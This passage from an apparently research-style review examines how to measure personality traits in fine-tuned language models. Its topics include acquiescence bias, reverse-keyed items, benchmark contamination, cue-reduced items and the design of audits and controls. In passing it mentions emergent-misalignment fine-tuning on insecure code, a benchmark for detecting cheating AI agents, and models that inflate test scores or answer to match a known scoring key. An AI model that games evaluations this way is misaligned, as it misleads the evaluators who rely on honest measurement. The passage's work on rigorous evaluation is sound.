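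Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, instead concludes that, in English, models are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Five models classified legal texts in response to differently worded questions. They were asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

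However, the published counts don't support this conclusion for the "disagree" question. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" choices in the neutral version. But someone who doesn't disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the "valid" choices. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,390 times, which is nearly three times its 479 "void" choices but less than half of its 2,915 "valid" choices.

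The "agree" and "disagree" questions work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of each pair, so half of all its answers should be "yes". The table shows Braun's English counts, out of 3,394 questions for each wording:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
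| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Analyzed this way, four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. Braun's evidence for "no" comes mostly from comparisons with the neutral question, which always listed the same option first, so a preference for first options could have produced it. The models' trouble understanding "disagree" may also have inflated the "yes" answers.

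Other results suggest that the bias has no universal direction. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias toward "no" on yes/no questions in all the models it tested, although it was usually smaller in larger models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". The biases in Meyer and colleagues' data also went in both directions. A researcher therefore needs to measure the particular model's bias before and after training, since a correction based on other models might have the wrong sign.

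### How fine-tuning could change the bias

None of these studies of bias compared a model before and after fine-tuning on personality items, but the two estimates are easy to apply to that case. Suppose a model averages 3 on both kinds of extraversion item, and a researcher trains it to answer 5 to forward-keyed items only. Afterward it averages 4.4 on forward-keyed items that were not in the training data. At least three things could have happened:

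| What the model learned | New forward-keyed items | New reverse-keyed items | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score on a BFI-like scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To answer like an extravert | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.40 |
| To agree | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.35 |
| Some of each | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.88 |

The model's answers to forward-keyed items are the same in all three cases, so testing on unseen items cannot distinguish them if those items are all forward-keyed. Even on the BFI-like scale, which has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, the model that only learned to agree gains 0.35 points.

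Including reverse-keyed items in the training data makes a model less likely to develop a habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content. Lulla and colleagues did this with their dark-trait items, so a model that always agreed would have been wrong about half the time. Researchers should still report the means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. For example, with those figures for the Llama model trained on BFI answers, readers could check whether a habit of disagreeing could explain its lower SD-3 scores, rather than guess from the scale averages.

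Some training sets are one-sided. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "I do not agree with this statement" to each of 66 statements such as "I insult people". They wanted the models to resist requests for harmful content and tested them on such requests, so they were not teaching to a questionnaire. But anyone who gave these models a Dark Triad inventory would have to consider that they might simply have learned to disagree. Merzouk and colleagues also trained versions on a mixture of desirable and undesirable statements, which would be a natural comparison, but they did not measure response bias.

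The closest evidence on one-sided training comes from models that answer questions about images. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested three models whose training data contained no "negative" instructions, such as questions about objects that are not in the picture. All three did worse on negative instructions than on positive ones. Later training can also reverse a bias. In *VaPR* (2025), models tended to answer "yes" after supervised fine-tuning, even when the right answer was "no", but answered "no" more often than "yes" after preference training, a change the paper attributes to better perception. A researcher therefore can't assume that the bias stays fixed during fine-tuning and cancels out of a before-and-after comparison.

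### More extreme answers

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model uses the ends of the scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiment and another on secure code as a control. They then had the original model and both fine-tuned copies answer the BFI while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. The original model gave a 1 or a 5 in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 60.4% for the copy trained on insecure code and 27.1% for the copy trained on secure code.

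Neither dataset was about personality, so training can evidently change BFI ratings without teaching the model anything about the traits. The secure-code control suggests that the content of the code mattered, at least on this inventory. On a questionnaire about moral values, however, extreme answers rose from 19% to 48% after training on secure code and to 73% after training on insecure code, so ordinary fine-tuning could produce more than half of the larger increase.

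Costa and Vicente ruled out one explanation, that the trained model could no longer follow the response instructions. They gave three versions of GPT-4o a table that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number next to a given letter. All three were right 300 times out of 300.

Reverse-keyed items can't distinguish a tendency to give extreme answers from a stronger trait, because both can move answers away from the midpoint in the same directions. If a model averages 3.8 on forward-keyed items and 2.2 on reverse-keyed ones, its trait estimate is 3.8 and its bias is zero. If training then doubles every answer's distance from the midpoint of 3, the means become 4.6 and 1.4, which raises the trait estimate to 4.6 and leaves the bias at zero. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their response model has no term for extreme answering.

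Traits that the training didn't target can provide a check for response bias, because a general tendency toward extreme answers should push them away from the midpoint too. Researchers can also run control training or train a second model in the opposite direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the original model put over 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of nine political questions. Two versions trained on opposite sports preferences both spread their answers much more widely, and in similar ways. If the researchers had trained only one version, this change in response style would have been easier to mistake for a change in political beliefs.

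### Misread items and unequal bias

The trait and bias estimates come from two means, so the response model always fits those means exactly, even when its assumptions are wrong. This can happen when the language model misreads some reverse-keyed items. In the first example, means of 4.6 and 3.8 gave a trait of 3.4 and a bias of 1.2, which describes a mildly extraverted model that tends to agree. But a very extraverted model, with a trait level of 4.6 and no bias, would produce the same means if it answered three-quarters of the reverse-keyed items as though they were forward-keyed. Its average on those items would then be 0.75 × 4.6 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 3.8, instead of the 1.4 expected if it read them all correctly.

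Models could plausibly misread reverse-keyed items because many contain a negation. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with "They should NOT rob the store", as if they had missed the "not". Such figures can overstate how much the models favor the action. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that under compound negation, 45.6% of the answers that seemed to endorse an action came with reasoning that opposed it. But a scorer who reads only the rating would make the same mistake on a personality inventory.

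Negation doesn't explain Meyer and colleagues' main result. When they left out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. This might not hold for a fine-tuned model, especially if its training data contained no negations, so the check is worth repeating after training.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, show that the problem becomes visible when researchers report the two kinds of item separately. They returned to their survey of Lithuanian employees, this time with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Most of these models seemed to agree more than people did. In five of them, almost all of the difference came from the reverse-keyed items, which suggests misreading more than a habit of agreeing. Microsoft-Decision-1 was an extreme case, with an expected rating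 of 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", compared with a human average of 1.86.

They also tested 47 ordinary language models and found a median bias of only 0.21 human standard deviations. But these models typically agreed less than people with forward-keyed items and more than people with reverse-keyed ones, and the two differences largely canceled out in the bias estimate. A small estimate therefore doesn't mean that a model responds to the direction of an item as clearly as people do. The models may have misread some items, held milder views or preferred the middle of the scale, which they chose for 38% of their answers, compared with 21% for people.

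Even a respondent who understands every item may have a different bias on forward-keyed items than on reverse-keyed ones. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on a short Big Five inventory, calls it improbable that people's tendency to agree is equal for the two kinds, or that it works the same way when an item contains a negation. If the bias is *b*<sub>f</sub> on forward-keyed items and *b*<sub>r</sub> on reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate is off by (*b*<sub>f</sub> − *b*<sub>r</sub>)/2. Training on forward-keyed items alone seems likely to create such a difference, because the model could learn to agree mainly with statements that resemble the training items. With a bias of 1.4 on forward-keyed items and 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait would appear to rise by half a point when it hadn't changed.

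More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. Researchers often use a random intercept model, which adds a separate factor for response bias. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* notes that this model also assumes the bias affects all items equally. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, a systematic evaluation of such models, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

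### A model that knows the key

The "trait" in the equations is a tendency to answer in line with the scoring key, which a model can have for reasons other than personality. Meyer and colleagues point out that socially desirable answering would appear as trait in their analysis, since desirability can reverse along with the key. Answers would also appear as trait if a model worked out which trait each item measures, and in which direction, and then answered to match a profile.

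*FATE-5* calculates its training answers from the scoring key, so the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers for any target add up to 6 on a five-point scale before rounding. A model that has learned this rule will show no response bias, even if it has learned only how to fill in questionnaires.

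## Reworded items and everyday requests

Balanced keying can't expose a model that works out which trait an item measures and answers to match. Rewording the items might, depending on which cues the new wording removes. A paraphrase changes the words but leaves the trait obvious, as when "Is talkative" becomes "Talks a lot". This removes the advantage of a model that has only memorized the original sentence, but not of one that recognizes extraversion.

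A cue-reduced item also hides the trait. Song and colleagues rewrote "Is talkative" as "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to ...". This still describes an extravert, but the reader has to infer the trait from the behavior. If a gain persists on paraphrased items but disappears on cue-reduced ones, the model has probably learned to answer by recognizing the trait.

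### Paraphrases and memory of the wording

In an early paraphrase check on social desirability, Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches. When a prompt contained 20 items instead of one, scores moved toward the desirable end by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.2 human standard deviations. The researchers then paraphrased the items by hand, in case the model was relying on memorized ones, and found a similar shift. Using only reverse-keyed items, written with negations, cut the shift from 0.81 points to 0.38. The effect evidently didn't require the original sentences, though its size depended on how the items were phrased.

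O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found much the same with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 comparisons, models gave more desirable answers when given a whole questionnaire than when given its items one at a time. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley warns that this design can't show that recognizing the test caused the difference, because a longer prompt differs in other ways too. The same objection applies to Salecha and colleagues' batches, but prompt length can't explain why telling GPT-4 what the test was had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once.

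Paraphrasing also changes the answers of models that nobody has trained on an inventory. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 paraphrased the BFI, and eight models changed 23% of their answers on average. A researcher who tests a fine-tuned model on paraphrases therefore needs the starting model's answers to the same paraphrases. Otherwise, ordinary sensitivity to wording could be mistaken for memorization.

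### When the paraphrases are in the training data

Paraphrases are a poor test of memory if the training data contain them too. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rephrase the questions of three benchmarks and trained small models on the results. They then tested the models on the original questions:

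| Benchmark | Model | Before training | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Developers usually look for leaked questions with an n-gram filter, which flags any training document that shares *n* consecutive words with a test. The rephrased questions escaped such filters. Leaked MMLU questions raised scores even when they were translated into Chinese.

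Personality inventories are harder still to protect this way, because their items are short. "Is outgoing, sociable" has three words, or nine with the BFI's opening phrase, "I see myself as someone who". A filter that looks for 13-word runs would miss an exact copy. Word-overlap filters are still used, though. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes one based on 8-grams and acknowledges that this filter will not find paraphrased or translated items.

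Yang and colleagues tested only questions whose rephrasings were in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training also helps on other questions. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on either exact copies of half of a benchmark's questions or "semantic duplicates" of them, which are new questions with the same underlying solution. The table shows accuracy on both halves for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Before training, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP.

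| Training data | MuSR, leaked half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, leaked half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose as much on the unseen half as on the leaked half. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at 28% to 30%, so the improvement may have been specific to the benchmark. This is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 24% on those puzzles and the model had never done much better. But semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, while those of a third benchmark hardly helped. The training answers contained worked reasoning by a stronger model, so some of the gains could be real improvements in solving such problems.

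If inventories behave like MuSR, comparing leaked with unseen items could miss score inflation completely, because scores on both would be inflated. Checking the training file would not help much either. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on duplicates they had found in Olmo's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

### Comparing questionnaires with everyday requests

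Researchers can also avoid inventory items and look at how a model responds to ordinary users. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues did this for eight open-weight models using Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real requests drawn from messages to chatbots, Reddit posts and letters to an advice column. In one, the writer wonders whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend. Each request comes with five prewritten responses.

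To link the responses to traits, the dataset's creators had 681 people rate how similar each response was to their own thinking and fill in short personality and values questionnaires. The creators tagged a response with a trait if people's scores on that trait had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings for the response.

Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would give each tagged response. A model's score for trait *c* is

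score(*c*) = (1/|*S*<sub>c</sub>|) Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|*R*<sub>c,s</sub>|) Σ<sub>r</sub> log *P*(*r* | *s*)

Here *S*<sub>c</sub> is the set of requests with at least one response tagged with the trait, and *R*<sub>c,s</sub> is the set of those responses for request *s*. The formula averages the log-probabilities within each request and then across requests, so a request with several tagged responses doesn't count extra. The researchers then ranked the five traits for each model and compared the ranking with the one from the BFI. They did the same for ten values, such as security and achievement. The table gives average rank correlations over the eight models:

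| Comparison | Big Five traits | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Long questionnaire and everyday requests | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Short questionnaire and everyday requests | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The gap is large, but 0.77 is a high bar for comparison because the short questionnaire is an abridged BFI. Ranking only five traits also gives a coarse measure. Agreement between the BFI and the requests ranged from −0.50 for two of the models to 0.90 for another.

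The scoring method may explain some of the disagreement. Each trait has its own set of requests, 53 for agreeableness but five for neuroticism, and a trait can rank low just because its responses are long or hard to predict. Averaging the log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length, still gave correlations of only 0.17 and 0.14 for the Big Five. A safer method would compare each tagged response with the other responses to the same request, so that differences between requests cancel out.

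Song and colleagues also measured how consistently each model answered items for the same trait. They used η², the share of variation in a model's item scores explained by the trait each item measures. On the BFI, η² averaged 0.49, compared with about 0.09 for randomly assigned trait labels. For everyday requests, it was no higher than with random labels.

### The human check and the fixed responses

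These results would mean little if the requests and the questionnaires also measured unrelated things in people. To check this, Song and colleagues divided the human raters into groups, used some groups to tag the responses and tested the tags on the rest. People identified more with responses that matched their own questionnaire profiles. For the Big Five, this relationship was statistically clear but tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.03.

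The second part of the check supports the comparison for values but not for personality. When the researchers scored the responses by human ratings instead of model probabilities, responses tagged with the same value had significantly similar scores, but responses tagged with the same Big Five trait did not. Because the analysis failed to detect Big Five consistency in people, its failure to detect it in the models' response probabilities is weak evidence that the models have no stable traits. The human data are also limited to people's ratings of responses they were shown, and don't include anything they wrote or did.

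Another limitation is that the models never write a response in this test. To see whether the fixed responses were plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten of its own for every request and ranked all 15 by probability. The best fixed response had a median rank of 4, but for both Gemma models the median was 11. This means that in at least half of the cases, all ten of the model's own responses were more probable than any of the five it was scored on. Its preferences among those five might still reflect a trait, but they are weak evidence of what a user would read.

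Song and colleagues describe their measure as something between a questionnaire and free text. Free text would be closer to normal use, but someone has to judge which trait it expresses, as the dialogue judges did for *FATE-5*, and those judgments introduce their own errors.

### Hiding the trait

One possible reason for the gap between the two profiles is that the wording of questionnaire items reveals what they measure. Song and colleagues tested this by using sentence embeddings to find the trait or value definition closest to each item. The closest definition was the right one for 77% to 81% of questionnaire items, depending on the questionnaire. For the responses to everyday requests, it was right 26% of the time for traits and 11% for values, compared with 20% and 10% for guessing.

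They then rewrote the BFI and the longer values questionnaire to make the traits and values less obvious, keeping the response format and the scoring direction:

| Original BFI item | Trait | Cue-reduced item |
|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | Extraversion | Leaves a party with three new phone numbers |
| Is sometimes rude to others | Agreeableness (reverse-keyed) | Sometimes cuts the waiter off mid-sentence with a sharp remark |
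| Tends to be lazy | Conscientiousness (reverse-keyed) | Leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear |
| Gets nervous easily | Neuroticism | Feels their heart race when the phone rings from an unknown number |

On the rewritten BFI, η² fell from 0.492 to 0.241, with declines in all eight models. After subtracting the 0.09 expected from random labels, the drop is from about 0.40 to 0.15, so more than half of the consistency disappeared. The drop varied a lot between models. Qwen3-30B went from 0.62 to 0.12, almost the random level, while Qwen3-235B only went from 0.32 to 0.29. On the values questionnaire, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with declines in five of the eight models, but this change was not statistically significant.

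The remaining consistency may not come from a stable trait, because the rewritten items still gave some hint of which trait they measured. The embeddings matched 48% of the cue-reduced BFI items to the right trait, well above chance. Some cues have to remain, since an item that gave no hint of its trait would hardly measure it.

A more serious objection is that the new items may be worse. A sociable person can leave a party without any phone numbers, and someone with a tidy desk may neglect the laundry. Narrow statements like these could also produce less consistent answers from people, and Song and colleagues report no test of the rewritten items on human respondents. However, the models' BFI rankings agreed better with the rankings from everyday requests after the rewriting, with the average correlation rising from 0.26 to 0.46. If the new items had only added noise, agreement should have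 fallen. The increase is uncertain with eight models and five traits, but we would expect it if recognition had been distorting the original scores.

For a fine-tuned model, the useful comparison would be between its gains over the starting model on the two versions. A lower absolute score on the cue-reduced version could just mean that that version's statements are more extreme.

### Scenarios built from inventory items

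In scenario tests, a model chooses a response to a situation instead of describing itself. The largest one based on these inventories is TRAIT, which Lee and colleagues built from the BFI and the SD-3. They used GPT-4 to expand the 71 items in the two inventories into 1,600 descriptions of personality. GPT-4 then turned each description into five scenarios, drawing on a large database of everyday situations, which produced 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it.

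In one example, the BFI's item about being outgoing and sociable becomes "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones". The scenario built from this description is about someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. The model must advise this person, with options that include walking alone and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class.

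If a model trained on BFI ratings also chose more extraverted options on TRAIT, it would have learned more than which digit to give. But TRAIT's content isn't independent of the BFI. It has more than 110 questions for every original item, and although the situations vary, all the extraversion questions derive from the same eight BFI statements. The description in the example still contains the word "sociable". Anyone who used TRAIT to test a model trained on the BFI and SD-3 would be testing it on elaborations of its training data.

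The trait may also be easy to recognize. Lee and colleagues asked two psychology professionals to judge whether options from a sample of 200 questions were high or low on the trait, and they were right 97.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the scoring is correct, but it also means that an expert can easily tell high options from low ones, and a capable language model probably can too. A model trained to match a profile might therefore apply that profile to these questions as well.

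TRAIT shows why a scenario test needs many questions. For 53% of the extraversion descriptions, a model's answers to the five scenarios split three to two. Coin flips would split that way 62.5% of the time, so one scenario is very weak evidence of a model's general tendency.

### Changes that reach the questionnaire but not the text

A steering experiment shows how much the form of the test can matter. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements out of ten that fit it best. As they strengthened the steering toward extraversion, the model switched from introverted to extraverted statements. They saw hardly any effect in its open-ended answers, though they judged this by reading the text, without a numerical measure. Five of the ten statements also came from the questionnaire they had used to derive the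 steering.

Prompts can have a similarly uneven effect. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion about a moral dilemma. The researchers had expected an agreeable respondent to give in more often.

The closest evidence on training comes from instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for agreeableness and two prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the matching scores from everyday requests rose in seven and fell in five. On the values questionnaire, instruction tuning also raised η² from 0.42 to 0.61 with the original items, but η² stayed at 0.45 with the cue-reduced items. This suggests the training strengthened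 the models' responses to values they could easily recognize. The BFI showed no consistent pattern like this, and four pairs of models are too few to settle the question.

None of these personality studies varied leakage during fine-tuning. Yang et al. and Spiesberger et al. did, but they used benchmarks with right answers, where a model that learns to solve more problems has gained a skill whatever the source. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained on BFI items would keep its gains on the cue-reduced versions, or whether those gains would change its responses to everyday requests.

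## What the experiments share, where they differ and what test design follows

None of the fine-tuning experiments described so far compared trained items, unseen items and everyday requests in the same models. Each covers part of that comparison:

| Experiment | Trained on | Nearest test | Farthest test | Controls | Strongest claim the design allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Mindset | Answers in character, then self-descriptions | MBTI questionnaire | – | None that separates the two stages | The model can report the type it learned |
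| Liu and colleagues | Thinking or Feeling answers to ordinary requests | 46-item questionnaire | Interpreting indirect replies | Same pairs with the preference swapped | The style of a model's answers affects its self-ratings |
| BIG5-CHAT | Dialogues labeled with a trait | Replies to new situations | Mathematics problems | Untrained models with the same trait prompt | DPO strengthens a named trait in dialogue |
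| FATE-5 | Dialogues, comments and answers to two inventories | BFI-2, which shares items with the BFI | Conversations | A version without inventory answers, in dialogue only | The model can report a profile on new items and partly express it |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Favorable BFI answers with reasons | SD-3 | SD-3 | Untrained model only | Training on one inventory changes answers to another |
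| Rajput and colleagues | Essays, with half of an inventory in the prompt | The other half | The other half | Essays without the items | Items in the prompt had no clear effect on whole profiles |
| Lulla and colleagues | Darkest answers to 36 or more items | SD3 | Deception game | Models trained on the opposite answers | Inventory answers can change choices on other short-answer tests |
| *Beyond Persona Prompting* | People's answers to 30 items | 20 unseen items | Questionnaires on four other constructs | Persona prompts; a network without a language model | The model learned how answers to new items depend on a profile |

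### Where the effect spread

In most of these experiments, training changed answers to items outside the training data. The clearest exception is the experiment by Rajput and colleagues, whose models saw inventory answers only in the prompt and learned to write essays. Four of the other experiments trained models to produce the inventory answers.

That difference is confounded with several others. *Beyond Persona Prompting* used a learning rate 20 times as high and trained for about 89,000 steps, compared with about 1,240 for the supervised runs with leaked items. Its essays expressed their authors' traits only weakly, and its test was so hard that untrained models failed it even when the prompt named the traits.

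Model size, training set size and the number of profiles per model can't explain the exception by themselves. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters generalized in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, 36 training items were enough for Lulla and colleagues, and *FATE-5* trained one model on many profiles and it still generalized.

Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can affect questionnaire results without inventory answers in the training data. The best summary is probably that the effect spread when the text the model learned to produce expressed the trait clearly. To test this, a researcher could put the same items in the prompt in one run and in the response in another, keeping everything else fixed.

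How far the effect extends is much less clear. The two experiments that measured free conversation, BIG5-CHAT and FATE-5, also trained on dialogue. Nobody has trained a model only on inventory answers and then measured its ordinary conversation.

### Auditing the overlap

A better design starts by comparing the training data with every planned test. In *PERSONA*, which steers a model's personality without fine-tuning, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 400 questions used to derive their steering vectors with the 800 scenarios in their dialogue benchmark. They used BERTScore, which matches each token in either text to the most similar token in the other, using embeddings that reflect the surrounding words. The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the two texts' average token similarities. Over all 320,000 pairs, the mean score was 0.08 and the maximum 0.21, well below the 0.5 to 0.6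 that they consider a typical threshold for similarity.

The maximum is more useful than the mean. Suppose a file of 1,000 training examples includes all 44 BFI items word for word. Only 44 of the 44,000 pairs are copies, so if the copies score 1 and the other pairs average 0.08, the overall mean is 0.081.

Even the maximum score can miss an item copied into a long prompt. Every word of the item has a match, so the recall is 1, but most of the prompt matches nothing in the item. If the precision is 0.1, the F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.1/1.1, or 0.18, which is lower than the highest score in *PERSONA*. It is safer to compare each item with the training data one sentence at a time.

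BERTScore can also miss leakage that involves little shared wording, such as the self-description "I'm an INFP". In *PERSONA*, the model answered each question under system prompts that told it to express or suppress a trait. The 400 texts in the audit contained only the questions, although the system prompts contained more information about the traits.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-layer audit that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. It looked for identical passages, retrieved near-duplicates and then assessed whether the tasks overlapped in meaning. The same sequence would suit personality data. Someone would read the closest matches for each item and classify them as copies, paraphrases or independent descriptions of the trait. The original audit left out reference answers and scoring criteria, but a personality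 audit should include the scoring key and the trait names because either can leak the desired answers.

Researchers should also check where the texts came from. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cheating by AI agents, lists samples from a common source as one way test information reaches a model. GPT-5.2 wrote the 40 questions about concrete situations in *PersonaManifold* (2026) by rephrasing items from the BFI, the TIPI and a third inventory. The questions therefore have the same weakness as TRAIT, though they could easily pass for an independent test.

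If an audit isn't possible, a paper can at least limit its claims. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) discloses that there is no record of a formal check for items shared between its 1,063 training prompts and its test prompts. It therefore claims separation only for five examples it explicitly held out.

### Splitting the items first

The researcher should split the inventory into a training half and a test half before generating any training data. If the language model that writes the self-descriptions is given the whole inventory, some of them will probably cover test items. The model should be given only the training half, and the audit should then check the self-descriptions.

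The two halves should have similar numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The BFI's extraversion scale has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so it can't be divided evenly. The BFI-2's has six of each, so three of each can go into training and the other three can be held out. Near-paraphrases should go into the same half. If the training answers come from people, some of those people should also be held out. *Beyond Persona Prompting* kept 3,944 of its 19,719 respondents out of training.

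Random assignment can still put the more easily changed items in one half. Swapping the halves in some runs would cancel this difference on average.

### Unseen items, new items and parallel forms

Newly written items have an advantage over held-out ones because they can't have been in the model's pretraining data. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used new questions to study how post-training changes the effect of a persona prompt. The researchers measured how much a model's answer changed when they changed one attribute of the persona, such as its risk tolerance. They then fitted two rules for predicting the effects after post-training from those before it. One rule used a single multiplier for all the effects, and the other used a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and task type.

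The more detailed rule can't fit the original 181 questions worse than the simpler one, so a good fit there proves little. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested both rules on 45 newly written questions. The detailed rule did better in six of seven pairs of models, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two.

They also settled the wording of a questionnaire-style prompt before running it on two of the pairs, then reused it for later pairs. For a personality test, it would make sense to freeze the new items and scoring rules before training, so that nobody can drop items whose scores don't change. New items also need to be tested on people to check that they measure the trait.

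Parallel forms can help show what the model learned. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each item in their questionnaire: the original, a paraphrase, and one describing a different example of the same narrow topic. They measured two dimensions of how models describe themselves, one covering distress, flaws and loss of control, and the other covering warmth, absorption and meaning. Across 41 models, scores on the same dimension correlated at 0.84 between versions, compared with 0.27 for scores on different dimensions.

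A researcher could train a model on the original items, then test it on those items, paraphrases of them, and new examples. A gain on the originals alone would suggest that the model memorized their wording. If scores also rose on the paraphrases but not on the new examples, the model probably learned what those particular statements mean. A gain on all three would show broader learning, though the model may have learned only to recognize the trait.

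Rewriting an item can also stop it from working. Plisiecki and colleagues found that items about warmth and meaning no longer measured their dimension when phrased as functions ("I process…") instead of experiences. Items are therefore worth testing before training, by prompting the model to show the trait strongly. If the prompt doesn't change the model's answer to an item, that item is unlikely to reveal a change from training.

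### A second inventory and a criterion measure

The unseen inventory should have a different origin from the training inventory, which rules out pairs such as the BFI and the BFI-2. Researchers should report forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately for every inventory, so that readers can estimate the response bias as Meyer and colleagues did.

The criterion should measure behavior rather than questionnaire answers, and researchers should state in advance which way they expect it to move. For extraversion, it could be how often the model suggests company when users ask how to spend a free evening. Judges who don't know which model wrote each reply could do the scoring. Researchers should also test the measure by prompting the untrained model to be outgoing. If that doesn't change its suggestions, they could conclude very little from a null result after training.

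### Control training

A comparison with the untrained model can't separate learning about the trait from practice with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a similar problem in ability tests. Among the 56 models they compared, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute.

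They then trained every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

To check the remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the problem by giving the practice to copies of the older models. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups on the practice data, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

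On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities of possible completions, but they had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as multiple choice with the options listed. This suggests that the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests, rather than that they had memorized the answers.

The remedy needs some adjustment for personality. Ability tests have right answers, so more practice generally helps, but practice in giving ratings could itself move a trait score. Extra practice after the trait training might also erase some of what the model had learned. A better control would be a separate copy of the same starting model, trained on the same number of examples, in the same format and with the same mix of digits. Its items could be statements about films or furniture.

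This control isolates the effect of the format. It can't rule out a general preference for flattering answers. Ruling that out would require another control, trained on desirable answers about a different trait. If the budget allows only one control, it should test the more plausible explanation, which for a model trained to be kind is probably the preference for flattering answers.

### Other traits and repeated training

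A claim about one trait also requires scores for the traits that training did not target, to check for the kind of general shift that Lulla and colleagues' models showed. The other traits can move somewhat, but the target trait should move clearly more.

Researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because results can vary between training runs as much as Llama's did on the BFI-2 in *Beyond Persona Prompting*. Testing one trained model many times doesn't measure this variation.

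### The item gap and the net gain

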